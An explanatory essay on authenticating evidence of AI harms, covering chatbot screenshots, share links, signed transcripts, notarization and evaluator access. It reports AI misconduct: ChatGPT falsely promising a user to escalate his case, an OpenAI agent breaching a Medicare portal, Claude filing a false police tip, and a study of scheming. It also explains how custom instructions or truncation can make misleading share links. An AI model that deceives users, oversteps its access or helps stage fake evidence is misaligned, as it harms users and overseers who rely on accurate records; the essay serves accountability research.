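# Do authentication requirements cause real but unverified evidence of AI harms to be dismissed?

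## What does it mean for evidence of an AI harm to be unverified?

Evidence that an AI system has harmed someone is unverified when nobody has yet checked whether the claim it is meant to support is true. Nearly all such evidence starts out unverified. A person who gets dangerous advice from a chatbot usually has a screenshot, sometimes a full copy of the exchange, and often only a memory. The company that runs the chatbot has logs of what the user typed and what the system replied, along with a good deal that the user never saw. Regulators, journalists and the people who maintain public incident databases have to decide what to do with the screenshot when they cannot see the logs.

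In the simplest case, a user posts a screenshot of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, and the company answers that it cannot confirm the exchange. The exchange may still have happened. The user may have forged the screenshot, but it is also possible that the company didn't look for the log, no longer has it, or found it and decided that privacy rules forbid saying so.

Something similar happened in May 2023 to Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled for years with an eating disorder. She tried Tessa, a chatbot that the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, was promoting as it shut its helpline. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023), Tessa told her that she could lose one to two pounds a week and should eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. Maxwell described the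 exchange on Instagram. Business Insider's *Eating disorder helpline that reportedly planned to fire its human staff* (2023) reports that NEDA's vice president of communications commented, "This is a flat out lie," and, by Maxwell's account, deleted the comment after seeing her screenshots. Less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

The official's disbelief may well have been sincere. The clinicians who designed Tessa had built it to give only prewritten answers, and NEDA's chief executive said that nobody had told the association about a later upgrade that let it compose new ones. (Cass, the company operating Tessa, said the contract covered the change.)

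### Four questions about one record

Verifying a report like Maxwell's means checking whether the record is genuine, whether it is complete, whether the harm happened, and whether the AI system caused it. A report that passes one of these checks may still fail the next.

Many records are not genuine. When screenshots of absurd AI Overviews (the AI-written summaries above Google's search results) spread online, Google replied in *AI Overviews* that many were fake, including some that seemed to give dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. It conceded in the same post that other "odd, inaccurate or unhelpful" results were real. Someone looking at a single screenshot could not easily tell whether it was genuine. Misleading screenshots of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user), also spread in early 2026. Kahn (2026),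 in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reports that a researcher investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. The researcher found that one showed a post that did not exist and traced the other two to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps.

A genuine record can still omit important context. In 2024 a user named Fraser asked Microsoft's Copilot whether he should "end it all". The chatbot first offered him encouragement, then suggested that maybe he had nothing to live for. He posted the prompt with the reply, and Fortune (2024) covered the ensuing dispute over whether he had tricked the bot, which he denied. A transcript of the whole session would largely settle that dispute. Companies raise the same objection in graver cases. When the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued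 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, the company replied that the complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context." Such an objection can be valid, but it does not necessarily refute the report. When The Guardian collected misleading health answers from AI Overviews, a Google spokesperson told the paper that many of its examples were "incomplete screenshots", according to Search Engine Journal. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that Google nonetheless withdrew the summaries for certain liver-test searches.

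Even a genuine and complete record may not involve anyone who was harmed. For PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025), the Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of conversations in which researchers posed as teenagers and ChatGPT, usually after a warning, gave them detailed plans for drug use. The conversations are good evidence of a hazard, but they don't show that a child was harmed. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, makes a similar distinction. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) usually classifies a wrong answer that nobody relied on as an "issue" and reserves "incident" for actual harm or a near miss.

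Cause is the hardest of the four. In January 2024 a reader sent the news site Ars Technica screenshots of strangers' conversations, including passwords, that had appeared in the reader's own ChatGPT history. OpenAI accepted that the conversations were there but said, in a statement that Android Authority's *ChatGPT appears to have leaked private conversations* (2024) printed in full, that someone had stolen the reader's login and used the account, so ChatGPT had leaked nothing. Laptop Mag's *ChatGPT leaks personal data* quotes OpenAI as saying that the conversations came from Sri Lanka. The reader did not believe OpenAI's explanation but could not check it, because ChatGPT gave users no way to review recent logins. If OpenAI was right, the screenshots were genuine and private data really was exposed, but the AI system was not to blame. Moltbook is a clearer example. Business Today (2026)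 reports that a widely shared post calling for spaces hidden from humans did appear on the site, but that a human pretending to be a bot had written it.

When someone has died, the cause can remain in dispute after every other question is settled. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports on a family suing OpenAI over the death of a user with epilepsy. What ChatGPT's advice contributed to her death is in dispute. In the Raine case, OpenAI disputed both the completeness of the evidence and the cause of death, telling the court that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused it (Claims Journal, 2025). The answer in such cases depends heavily on what "cause" means. Atherton and McGregor ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, and add that a system can be implicated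 without being the sole or main cause. A death could therefore belong in the database even if the company denies being responsible for it.

Authentication means showing that a record is what someone says it is and that nobody has altered it. Verification means checking that the claim made with the record is true, including its context and the harm alleged. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on journalism, illustrates the difference with a photograph of a missile fragment outside a school in Israel. An investigator could establish that the photograph was real without knowing whether the missile was Iranian, so reporters had to ask weapons experts. Authenticating a chatbot transcript can establish whether it is genuine and, in part, whether it is complete. A digital signature or a company's share link might show that nobody edited the transcript,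 but it wouldn't show what was said in last week's conversation or what the user did next.

### Who holds the evidence

Users can show what appeared on their screens, occasionally in great detail. Over nearly a month, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands, and he kept transcripts longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, analysed them with Brooks's permission and found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent him. But a user cannot show from a transcript what the company knew at the time, or whether anyone there read the conversation.

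Bystanders are in a worse position because they depend on what the user shares. In her declaration, a woman suing OpenAI under the name Doe describes a ChatGPT user who sent false psychological reports about her to her friends and colleagues. Her evidence that OpenAI deactivated his account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and then restored it is an email he copied her on, which is attached as an exhibit to Doe (2026). She also has a screenshot he sent from his account, but she cannot open the conversations behind it. Relatives sometimes have the conversations themselves. The mother of a young man named Sam gave SFGATE 18 months of his conversation logs, over the course of which ChatGPT began coaching him on taking drugs.

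An employee may have seen the logs and the internal argument about them, but often cannot disclose either without breaking a duty of confidence. The best-informed witness may therefore be able to provide the least evidence.

Outside evaluators can try to reproduce the reported behavior. Fortune (2023) reported that after Maxwell's post, a psychologist, Alexis Conason, got Tessa to misbehave in the same way and published her own screenshots. Such independent corroboration is strong evidence because it removes most of the reason to suspect a forgery. Failure to reproduce an answer is much weaker evidence that a report is false. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT 'Nearly Kills' Woman After Falsely Claiming Poisonous Plant is Safe* reports that ChatGPT assured a woman from a photograph that a plant was not poison hemlock, then said that it was when given the image again on another device. An evaluator who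 had seen only the second answer would have doubted a true story. Google's advice to people who met strange AI Overviews, to run the search themselves, has the same weakness, because answers vary and companies change them. IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* reports that after Google withdrew its liver-test summaries, slightly reworded searches could still bring them up.

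The company behind an AI system can see more of what happened in an incident than anyone else. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists three kinds of information an investigator needs: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. It notes that developers and deployers may hold details that nobody else can report. Those details sometimes help establish whether evidence is real. In June 2024, a post on X seemed to show a Russian troll account exposed by a ChatGPT error message. Anyone who knew the format could see that the code in the message was malformed, but it took OpenAI to connect the hoax to an account on its own service, which had been generating argumentative replies for the same X user (OpenAI, *Hoax*, 2024).

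A report is lab-verified when the company that built or runs the system confirms it, usually from its own logs. Such confirmation is valuable, but a company is also an interested party and may know less than it thinks. NEDA's chief executive told Business Insider that the association had not seen messages of the kind Maxwell reported with any previous user. Yet Michigan Public found that in October 2022 NEDA had passed on another organisation's screenshots of Tessa urging a user to eat only "healthy" snacks. The head of Cass mentioned a further episode in early 2023 but declined to describe it, citing user privacy, and NEDA's chief executive said she did not know which episode he meant. In a case like this, the lack of company confirmation is poor evidence that nothing happened.

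### Where the demand for proof falls

How much proof it is reasonable to ask for depends on what someone is about to do with the report, and the demand can arise at five stages.

The first is intake, where an organisation receives a report and records it. OpenAI asks people who contact its support staff for the email address on their account, request numbers for problems with its programming interface, and screenshots. A customer can provide these, but a bystander like Doe doesn't have them for the account that matters. Other intake channels accept allegations without proof. For example, FedScoop (2025) published a complaint about ChatGPT that cites the law on unfair business practices and asks for an investigation into shared chats appearing in search engines. Some reports never reach intake. When Brooks told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to hear about his case, it replied that it would "escalate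 this conversation internally", which Adler counts among its false promises.

Authentication mostly happens during the next stage, investigation. Investigators can request the logs, but the reporter generally cannot, so requiring authenticated logs before opening an investigation demands evidence that usually only an investigation can obtain. Skipping the investigation also leaves the causes unknown. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself; someone has to work out why the incidents happened.

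A journalist or database editor decides whether to publish the report and how to word it. OpenAI complained that Ars Technica had published the story of the strangers' chats before the company finished its inquiry. The AI Incident Database publishes allegations without deciding whether each one is true, and marks them with words such as "allegedly".

At the policy stage, a company changes a product or a government changes a rule. NEDA switched off the Tessa chatbot based on screenshots, which seems right because a chatbot is easy to switch back on and its users were vulnerable. The last stage, penalty, covers fines, damages and bans. Mistakes at this stage do the most damage to the accused, and a strict standard of proof is easiest to defend here. Problems arise when an organisation applies the standard suited to a penalty at intake.

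### Discounting, dismissal and the claim at issue

Discounting a report means giving it less weight because it lacks authentication. This is sometimes justified. After the Moltbook screenshots, for example, it was sensible for a reader to give the next screenshot less credence. False dismissal means setting aside a true report, while a false alarm means acting on a false one.

Lowering one's confidence in a report is different from refusing to look at it. An editor who doubts a screenshot, says so, files it and asks for the rest of the conversation has discounted the report, but she can raise her estimate if a second user turns up with the same answer. An official who declares the report a lie before seeing the screenshot has rejected evidence that might have changed his mind. Careful readers will also make some false dismissals, since a fair look at thin evidence can still lead to the wrong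 answer, but they leave a file that someone can reopen. Refusal is also easy for anyone with something to hide. Schellmann and colleagues observe that calling a true report fake now takes almost no effort. The liar's dividend is what a person or organisation gains by doing so.

The charge against authentication requirements, then, is a chain with four links:

1. Someone who receives reports of AI harm demands authentication.
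2. People with true reports often cannot supply it.
3. The recipients dismiss those reports for that reason.
4. The loss from those dismissals outweighs the harm of the false reports that the demand keeps out.

Each link needs its own evidence. For the first, one must find the demand for authentication and establish whether it is a written requirement, a preference for better sources, or a reader's private disbelief, which changing the rules will not remove. Atherton and McGregor, for example, state a preference when they rank screenshots with no recoverable origin among the sources to avoid where possible. For the second, one must find out what evidence people who report harms actually have. Maxwell had screenshots, so the second link failed in her case and the disbelief did not last. A user who had closed the window without saving anything would have had a much harder time.

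The third link is the hardest to document. Dismissed reports leave few traces, and nobody can show that a dismissal was wrong until later evidence confirms the report, so the known cases are mainly those that were later confirmed. Assessing the fourth link requires counting the forgeries and mistakes as well as the true reports lost, and judging how much harm each does at the stage where authentication is demanded.

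## How can a record of an AI conversation be authenticated, and who controls the proof?

Most people who report harm by a chatbot can offer a screenshot, some copied text, a data export or a share link to a public page on the company's website that shows the conversation. The company has its server logs. A signed transcript, which an outsider could check without contacting the company, is technically straightforward but still mostly a proposal. The table lists these records roughly from weakest to strongest.

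| Record | Who can make it | How someone could falsify it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Anyone looking at the screen | Change the page in the browser, then capture it | Everything off the screen |
| Copied text | Anyone who can open the conversation | Type something else | Settings, images and often dates |
| Data export | The account holder | Edit the files after downloading them | Whatever the company records for its own use |
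| Share link | The account holder, on some plans | Stage the conversation before sharing it | Hidden instructions, memory, some files and sometimes earlier messages |
| Server log | The company | Alter or withhold it from inside the company | Events away from the service |
| Signed transcript | Whoever holds the signing key | Change the record before signing, or steal the key | Anything the recording software missed |

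The ranking is rough because a record can be hard to forge and still leave out most of what matters. Copied text is as easy to invent as a screenshot, but it is usually longer, which makes it less open to the complaint that the user picked out the worst lines. Length also used to make forgery somewhat harder because inventing thousands of messages took months, but a language model can now write them in an afternoon.

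Forging a screenshot takes almost no skill. In a 2023 article, the Harvard Library Innovation Lab published a deliberately forged screenshot in which ChatGPT, asked why signed provenance information matters, appeared to reply that maybe it doesn't. The reply had been rewritten in the browser, where any visitor can change a page's text on their own machine, before the screenshot was taken. Software that looks for signs of image editing would be of little use here, because the image itself was never edited.

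A data export looks more official because the company compiles it. According to OpenAI's help page *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, an export from a personal account lists the user's share links with an ID for each conversation, so an investigator can match the export to a link. But the files are ordinary text that the user can edit before passing them on.

A server log is the most complete of these records, and a user cannot easily tamper with it, but it can still contain words the model never produced. Developers who reach a model through a company's programming interface often resend the whole conversation with each request, and they can write the model's earlier "replies" themselves. The log would then accurately record what the developer sent, including any invented replies. The company could check those replies against its logs of the earlier requests, if it still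 had them.

### Can someone fake a share link?

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched more than 183,000 transcripts posted on X for signs of scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer does not share) and related behavior. They identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, using screenshots and share links as evidence. They treat the links as highly reliable because they "cannot be doctored or faked".

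A user cannot rewrite a reply on a page that the company hosts, but can stage the conversation by getting the model to produce the reply and then sharing a page that doesn't show how. A forger can also build a copy of the page on another site, so OpenAI tells people to check that the link uses the chatgpt.com domain.

The easiest way to make a shared link misleading is probably through custom instructions, which a user writes once and ChatGPT applies to every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* confirms that people who open a shared link do not see them. Free users get 1,500 characters and most paying users 5,000, which is enough to tell the model to call every mushroom edible. If the model complied, the link would show an unaltered conversation in which an innocent question gets a dangerous answer.

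A conversation record may also omit saved information that shaped a reply. ChatGPT can draw on past chats, saved memories, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, and it sometimes lists these sources below a reply. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that shared links omit this list, and that even the full list may not show every factor behind a response. Google's chatbot Gemini also lets users save information for later chats, and *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives the example "Always give me vegetarian recipes." A reader who saw only the recipes might attribute the lack of meat to the model rather than to the user's saved instruction.

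A user can also cut off the start of the conversation. OpenAI allows a link to a single response, and Google allows a link to one prompt and its reply, so someone could spend twenty messages setting up a fictional scene and share only the last. Google includes the name of a Gem (a customized version of Gemini) in the shared chat but lets the user decide whether to include its instructions. Shared Claude chats omit attached files, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*, so a reply that looks spontaneous may be following instructions in a document that viewers can't open.

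A link is therefore good evidence that the model produced certain words, but much weaker evidence that it did so unprompted. This matters a great deal for claims about scheming, where the user's hidden instructions could fully explain the output, and less for someone who followed a chatbot's advice and got hurt. The omissions also make it harder for honest reporters to show what led to a harmful reply. If the reply grew out of weeks of remembered conversation, as may happen with a user like Brooks, a link to the last exchange will not show that history.

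Shared links can also change or disappear. The owner of a ChatGPT link can update the snapshot behind it, and deleting the conversation removes the link. Google deletes Gemini links after six months by default. Once a link is gone, an investigator's saved copy of the page is little better as evidence than copied text, unless an independent web archive also captured the page.

People reporting from a workplace may have no link that outsiders can open. Members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot create public links, and only members of a ChatGPT workspace can open links made in it. OpenAI also does not offer data exports from ChatGPT Business workspaces. An employee who sees a workplace chatbot do something dangerous may therefore have to rely on a screenshot, which is the easiest record to dismiss.

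### How a signed transcript works

*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) describes a common format for recording what AI agents do and signing the record. It is a draft submitted in February 2026 to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards.

1. While the conversation runs, a recording tool writes each event to a file. The format has separate entries for messages, requests to outside tools, the tools' results, the model's reasoning where available, and system events such as the start of a session. The file also names the model and its provider.
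2. When the conversation ends, or at set checkpoints, software passes the file through a hash function. The draft's default, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.
3. The signer has a private key, which is a very large secret number. Software combines it with the fingerprint to produce a signature, and attaches the signature to the record.
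4. The signer publishes a matching public key. Anyone can compute the fingerprint again and use the public key to test whether the signature fits.

Let *m* be the record, *H* the hash function, *sk* the private key and *pk* the public key. The signer computes *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*)), and a reader accepts the record only if Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*) returns true. Nobody without *sk* can feasibly produce an *s* that passes. The reader can run this check without an account, access to the logs or a reply from the company.

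The test shows that the holder of the key signed exactly this file. But as Birkholz and colleagues write, a valid signature "does not guarantee the truthfulness of its contents", and nobody can detect changes made before signing. An agent that controls its own recording can leave entries out or invent them, which is why the format names the recording tool separately from the agent. Anyone who steals the private key can forge records that look exactly like genuine ones. The signer also supplies the times in the file, so they are unverified unless an outside service has stamped them.

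A company can also try to disown a record it signed by claiming that someone stole its key, and the signature alone cannot disprove this. The draft therefore points to transparency services, which keep a register that nobody can change undetected and issue a dated receipt for each record. A receipt from July would make it much harder for a company to disown the record in October.

How useful a signature is to an injured user depends mainly on who makes it. If the company signs each reply as it sends it and gives the user a copy, the user has excellent evidence. If the user's own software signs the file, the signature shows only that the user vouches for it, which nobody disputes. The draft by Birkholz and colleagues is largely for organizations that run agents and have to show auditors what those agents did. The Harvard lab's 2023 proposal was closer to what users need. It suggested a download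 button beside each ChatGPT answer that would produce a file containing OpenAI's signature, and a shared database of fingerprints that the public could use to check whether a text came from a participating company.

Neither idea is an established standard yet. Birkholz and colleagues told an IETF meeting that agent logs were proprietary and that no IETF standard existed for records that work across companies. Their first draft was due to expire on 29 August 2026. Their second version, dated two days after that, contains the same warnings about what a signature can establish.

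### Proof without the company's help

A user might still be able to prove what a website sent without the company's cooperation, but TLS (Transport Layer Security), the encryption that protects ordinary web traffic, doesn't provide that proof on its own. When a browser connects to a chatbot's site, the site proves its identity with a certificate, and the two sides agree on a set of secret keys. The site then uses those keys to compute a code for each message, which lets the browser check that nobody altered the message on the way. But the browser has the same keys, so a user could compute a valid code for a reply the site never sent. A saved copy of the session therefore can't prove to anyone else what the site sent.

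TLSNotary, an open-source project, avoids this problem by adding a second party, the notary, while the connection is open. The user's computer and the notary each hold part of the browser's keys and do the browser's side of the work together through secure multi-party computation, which lets two computers calculate a joint result without showing each other their secrets. To the chatbot's site, it looks like an ordinary visit. The user cannot forge a reply without the notary's part of the keys, and the notary cannot read the conversation because it handles only encrypted data. Afterwards, the user can reveal some passages and black out the rest, and a reader can check that the revealed passages belong to the session the notary witnessed.

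In some similar schemes, the notary relays and records the encrypted traffic between the user and the site. This is faster, but it adds the assumption that the user cannot interfere with the connection between the notary and the site.

All of these schemes require trusting someone else. If the user and the notary collude, they can combine their keys and forge any record. A journalist who acts as the notary knows she hasn't colluded, but her readers have to take her word for it. Everyone also relies on the certificates that identify websites and on the software working as designed.

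Notarized pages have the same weaknesses as share links, since they show only what the site sent. A user could also notarize the settings page, which would show any custom instructions that applied to the conversation if nobody had changed them since. Few people have notarization software running when a chatbot gives them bad advice. But chatbots usually keep a history, so a user may be able to reopen the conversation and notarize it later, provided that neither the user nor the company has deleted it.

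### What signatures cannot cover

If the company behind Tessa had signed every reply and Sharon Maxwell had produced a signed copy of the chatbot's dieting advice, NEDA could not have called the exchange a lie. Maxwell would still have needed other evidence of its context and any harm it caused. Court certification of electronic records has the same limit.

Signing creates a new danger for employees who leak records. Each signature is distinctive, so anyone who sees the same signed record in two places can match the copies. Birkholz and colleagues warn that session identifiers can link records over time and reveal how an organization is structured, and that the files may expose folder and code repository names. They also want a log of who opened which record and when. A company that found one of its signed transcripts in a newspaper could look up the session in that log and see which employees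 had opened it. The source could not black out the identifying details without breaking the signature. A retyped extract would be much safer for the source, but the company could deny it much more easily.

A format could reduce this problem by letting the source reveal parts of a record separately, much as TLSNotary does. It could not help with evidence that was never in a transcript. In the Doe case, the alarming event was OpenAI's decision to restore the user's account. Authenticating every message the user sent to ChatGPT would not show who restored the account, or why. The evidence for that, if it exists, is in emails, meeting notes and people's memories. An engineer who warned a manager aloud that a product was unsafe has no record of the warning to authenticate. Requiring authenticated records would therefore tend to favor reports about what a model wrote over reports about what a company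 knew, although the second kind may be more serious.

### The company may be the last to notice

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government was not told until September, Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

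A smaller case in July involved Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model that submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026), the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The police had the tip from the start but did not know its origin. Suppose a clerk had guessed in July that an AI agent wrote it and had reported this to a regulator. She would have had no proof. If asked, Anthropic might have answered honestly that it knew of no such event, because it had not yet found it. A rule that regulators act only on lab-verified reports would have excluded a true report for about two months, even though no one had lied or hidden anything.

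The two cases give reason to doubt that a company with the logs knows what is in them. A log helps only once someone searches it for the right event, and an outsider's unproven report may be the reason to search. Neither case shows that a real report was dismissed, though, and in Philadelphia the filter or person that marked the tip as spam reached a sensible result.

### Reasons for keeping the logs closed

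Companies have several reasons for not opening their logs, the most obvious being privacy. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, and Birkholz and colleagues add that records may contain passwords and the model's sensitive inferences about a user. Privacy is a strong reason not to publish logs or let strangers search them, but it does little to justify refusing to confirm a conversation to the person who had it.

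Security is a stronger reason for withholding information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of the company's safety information could be useful to malicious actors. A full transcript of someone extracting weapons advice from a model is evidence of a failure, but it also shows others how to repeat it. Anthropic's remaining reason is commercial sensitivity, and it gives computing resources and training as examples. Competitors would like to have that information, but the company decides what counts as sensitive, and outsiders cannot judge the decision without seeing the material.

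Product design adds to the secrecy. Some providers encrypt the model's reasoning before it leaves their servers. A business that runs such a model may have a complete record of its agent's actions but still need the provider's cooperation to see the reasoning behind them.

### What outside evaluators may publish

The companies' main answer to these problems has been to give selected outsiders access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the arrangement covers six people, working in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks.

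Under terms reported by Сизов (2026) in the Ukrainian news article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, METR publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

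OpenAI announced its own arrangement in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope and publish independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay may be reasonable while engineers fix a security hole, but confirmation that arrives months late may be of little use to someone trying to have a complaint taken seriously.

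METR's first long stay at Anthropic shows how much such terms can matter. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the group had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people there from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews with staff. The interviews are important because they cover things that no transcript contains. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

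METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

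For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the narrow categories it had announced in October. This may be because METR's work began two months before the announcement. METR therefore asks readers to accept a conclusion without seeing the best evidence for it. Users who report harm are often in the same position, because they believe their claim but cannot show the record behind it. Readers are willing to consider METR's conclusion partly because of its reputation and partly because it could state exactly what kind of material it was leaving out.

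Heavy redaction can be avoided. METR ran an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. How much a company redacts probably depends on the subject, since the speed of its research is closer to its trade secrets than the behavior of its agents is.

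Access has also revealed information that Anthropic had not told the public. In its public risk report in August, the company stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR was thus publicly disagreeing with Anthropic on a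 point that outsiders could not have checked.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. It adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The last point seems the most serious, because METR's access depends on the company it assesses, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners for findings it dislikes. METR's willingness to disagree in public is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly, but it doesn't make METR's access more secure.

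Outside access therefore deals with part of the conflict of interest. The company no longer has the only informed opinion, and it cannot easily suppress a conclusion it dislikes. But it chose the evaluators, and it still controls much of the evidence others would need to check their conclusion. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatable tests would help because other people could run them without seeing any logs.

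These agreements do even less for individual complaints. They are between companies and evaluators, so a user with a disputed screenshot is not a party to either. METR could examine one person's case as part of its work on incidents, but a team of six cannot do this for all the users of a service like Claude. A modest extension would let evaluators check a sample of disputed conversations against the logs and publish how often the company's answer was right. This would expose few trade secrets and give regulators and journalists some idea of how far to trust a company when it says it cannot confirm a conversation.

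## How much should missing authentication lower belief in a report?

How much missing authentication should lower belief in a report depends mainly on how many people with true reports could have authenticated them. Missing authentication is strong evidence against a report if nearly all of them could, and almost no evidence if hardly any could.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, puts numbers on this. It is simplest to state in odds. If 300 reports out of 1,000 are true and 700 are false, the odds that any one of them is true are 300:700, or 3:7. New evidence multiplies the odds:

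odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

For a report that arrives without authentication, the likelihood ratio is

P(no authentication, if the report is true) ÷ P(no authentication, if the report is false)

where P means probability. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more a reader should doubt the report.

If nobody can authenticate a false report, the second probability is 1, and the result depends on how many of the 300 people with true reports can authenticate theirs.

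| True reporters who can authenticate | Likelihood ratio | True reports among the unauthenticated | Chance that an unauthenticated report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 270 of 970 | 27.8% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 150 of 850 | 17.6% |
| 90% | 0.1 | 30 of 730 | 4.1% |

When 10% of true reports can be authenticated, learning that a report has no authentication lowers its probability only slightly, from 30% to 27.8%. When 90% can be, the probability drops to 4.1%, which justifies scepticism. Accepting only authenticated reports excludes all 700 false reports in both cases, but it also excludes 270 true reports in the first case and 30 in the second. On these assumptions, the likelihood ratio equals the share of true reports excluded, so the rule excludes the most true reports when missing authentication is the weakest evidence against a report.

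Nobody knows the percentage, and it depends on what the recipient will accept. Among people with personal ChatGPT accounts, it may be fairly high if a share link is enough, but it is close to zero if the recipient requires a signed transcript.

The assumption about false reports also overstates the value of authentication, because hoaxers can stage a conversation and share a genuine link to it. If 20% of false reporters did this and only 10% of true reporters could send a link, the likelihood ratio for a missing link would be 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or about 1.13. An unauthenticated report would then be slightly more likely to be true than the average report (270 of 830, or 32.5%). This probably isn't typical, but it could happen with reports that bring their authors attention or money.

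Most people who post a screenshot have never heard of authentication, so its absence from a first report is weak evidence against the report. Its absence is stronger evidence if an investigator asks for a share link, explains how to make one, and gets no reply.

### When silence counts against someone

Economists have a well-known argument for treating silence as an admission. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates it with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing or something vague, but cannot lie. If the box held three apples, the seller could have said "at least three" and charged more, so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, a buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly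 six. Sellers who understand this disclose the true number, because buyers would otherwise assume the worst.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. He states that the result requires that disclosure cost nothing and that the buyer be able to detect when the salesman is withholding something. He suggests a way to model a salesman whose concealment nobody can detect, but does not explore that case.

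Later work showed how much depends on those conditions. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers withhold information whose release would not hurt their firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't be sure the manager has any information. A manager with bad news can keep quiet and pass for one with no news, and investors who assume the worst will often be wrong. Disclosure costs have a similar effect, because a manager with mildly good news may decide publishing it isn't worth the expense.

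Some users come close to meeting the conditions. Someone who has a personal account, still has the conversation and has already posted part of it can make a share link in a few seconds. If they refuse to send one and give no reason, that should count against the report. Milgrom also finds that when a buyer can take in only a few facts, the salesman will show the most favorable ones. Likewise, a reader who sees three screenshots from a long conversation should assume that the user picked the most striking ones, which is a reason to ask for the rest.

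Many users can't easily provide a record of the conversation they are complaining about. OpenAI says a deleted chat disappears from the user's account immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. Someone who deleted an upsetting conversation and complained two months later may therefore have nothing to disclose. Others still have the record but have strong reasons not to share it, because the conversation also covers their health or their marriage.

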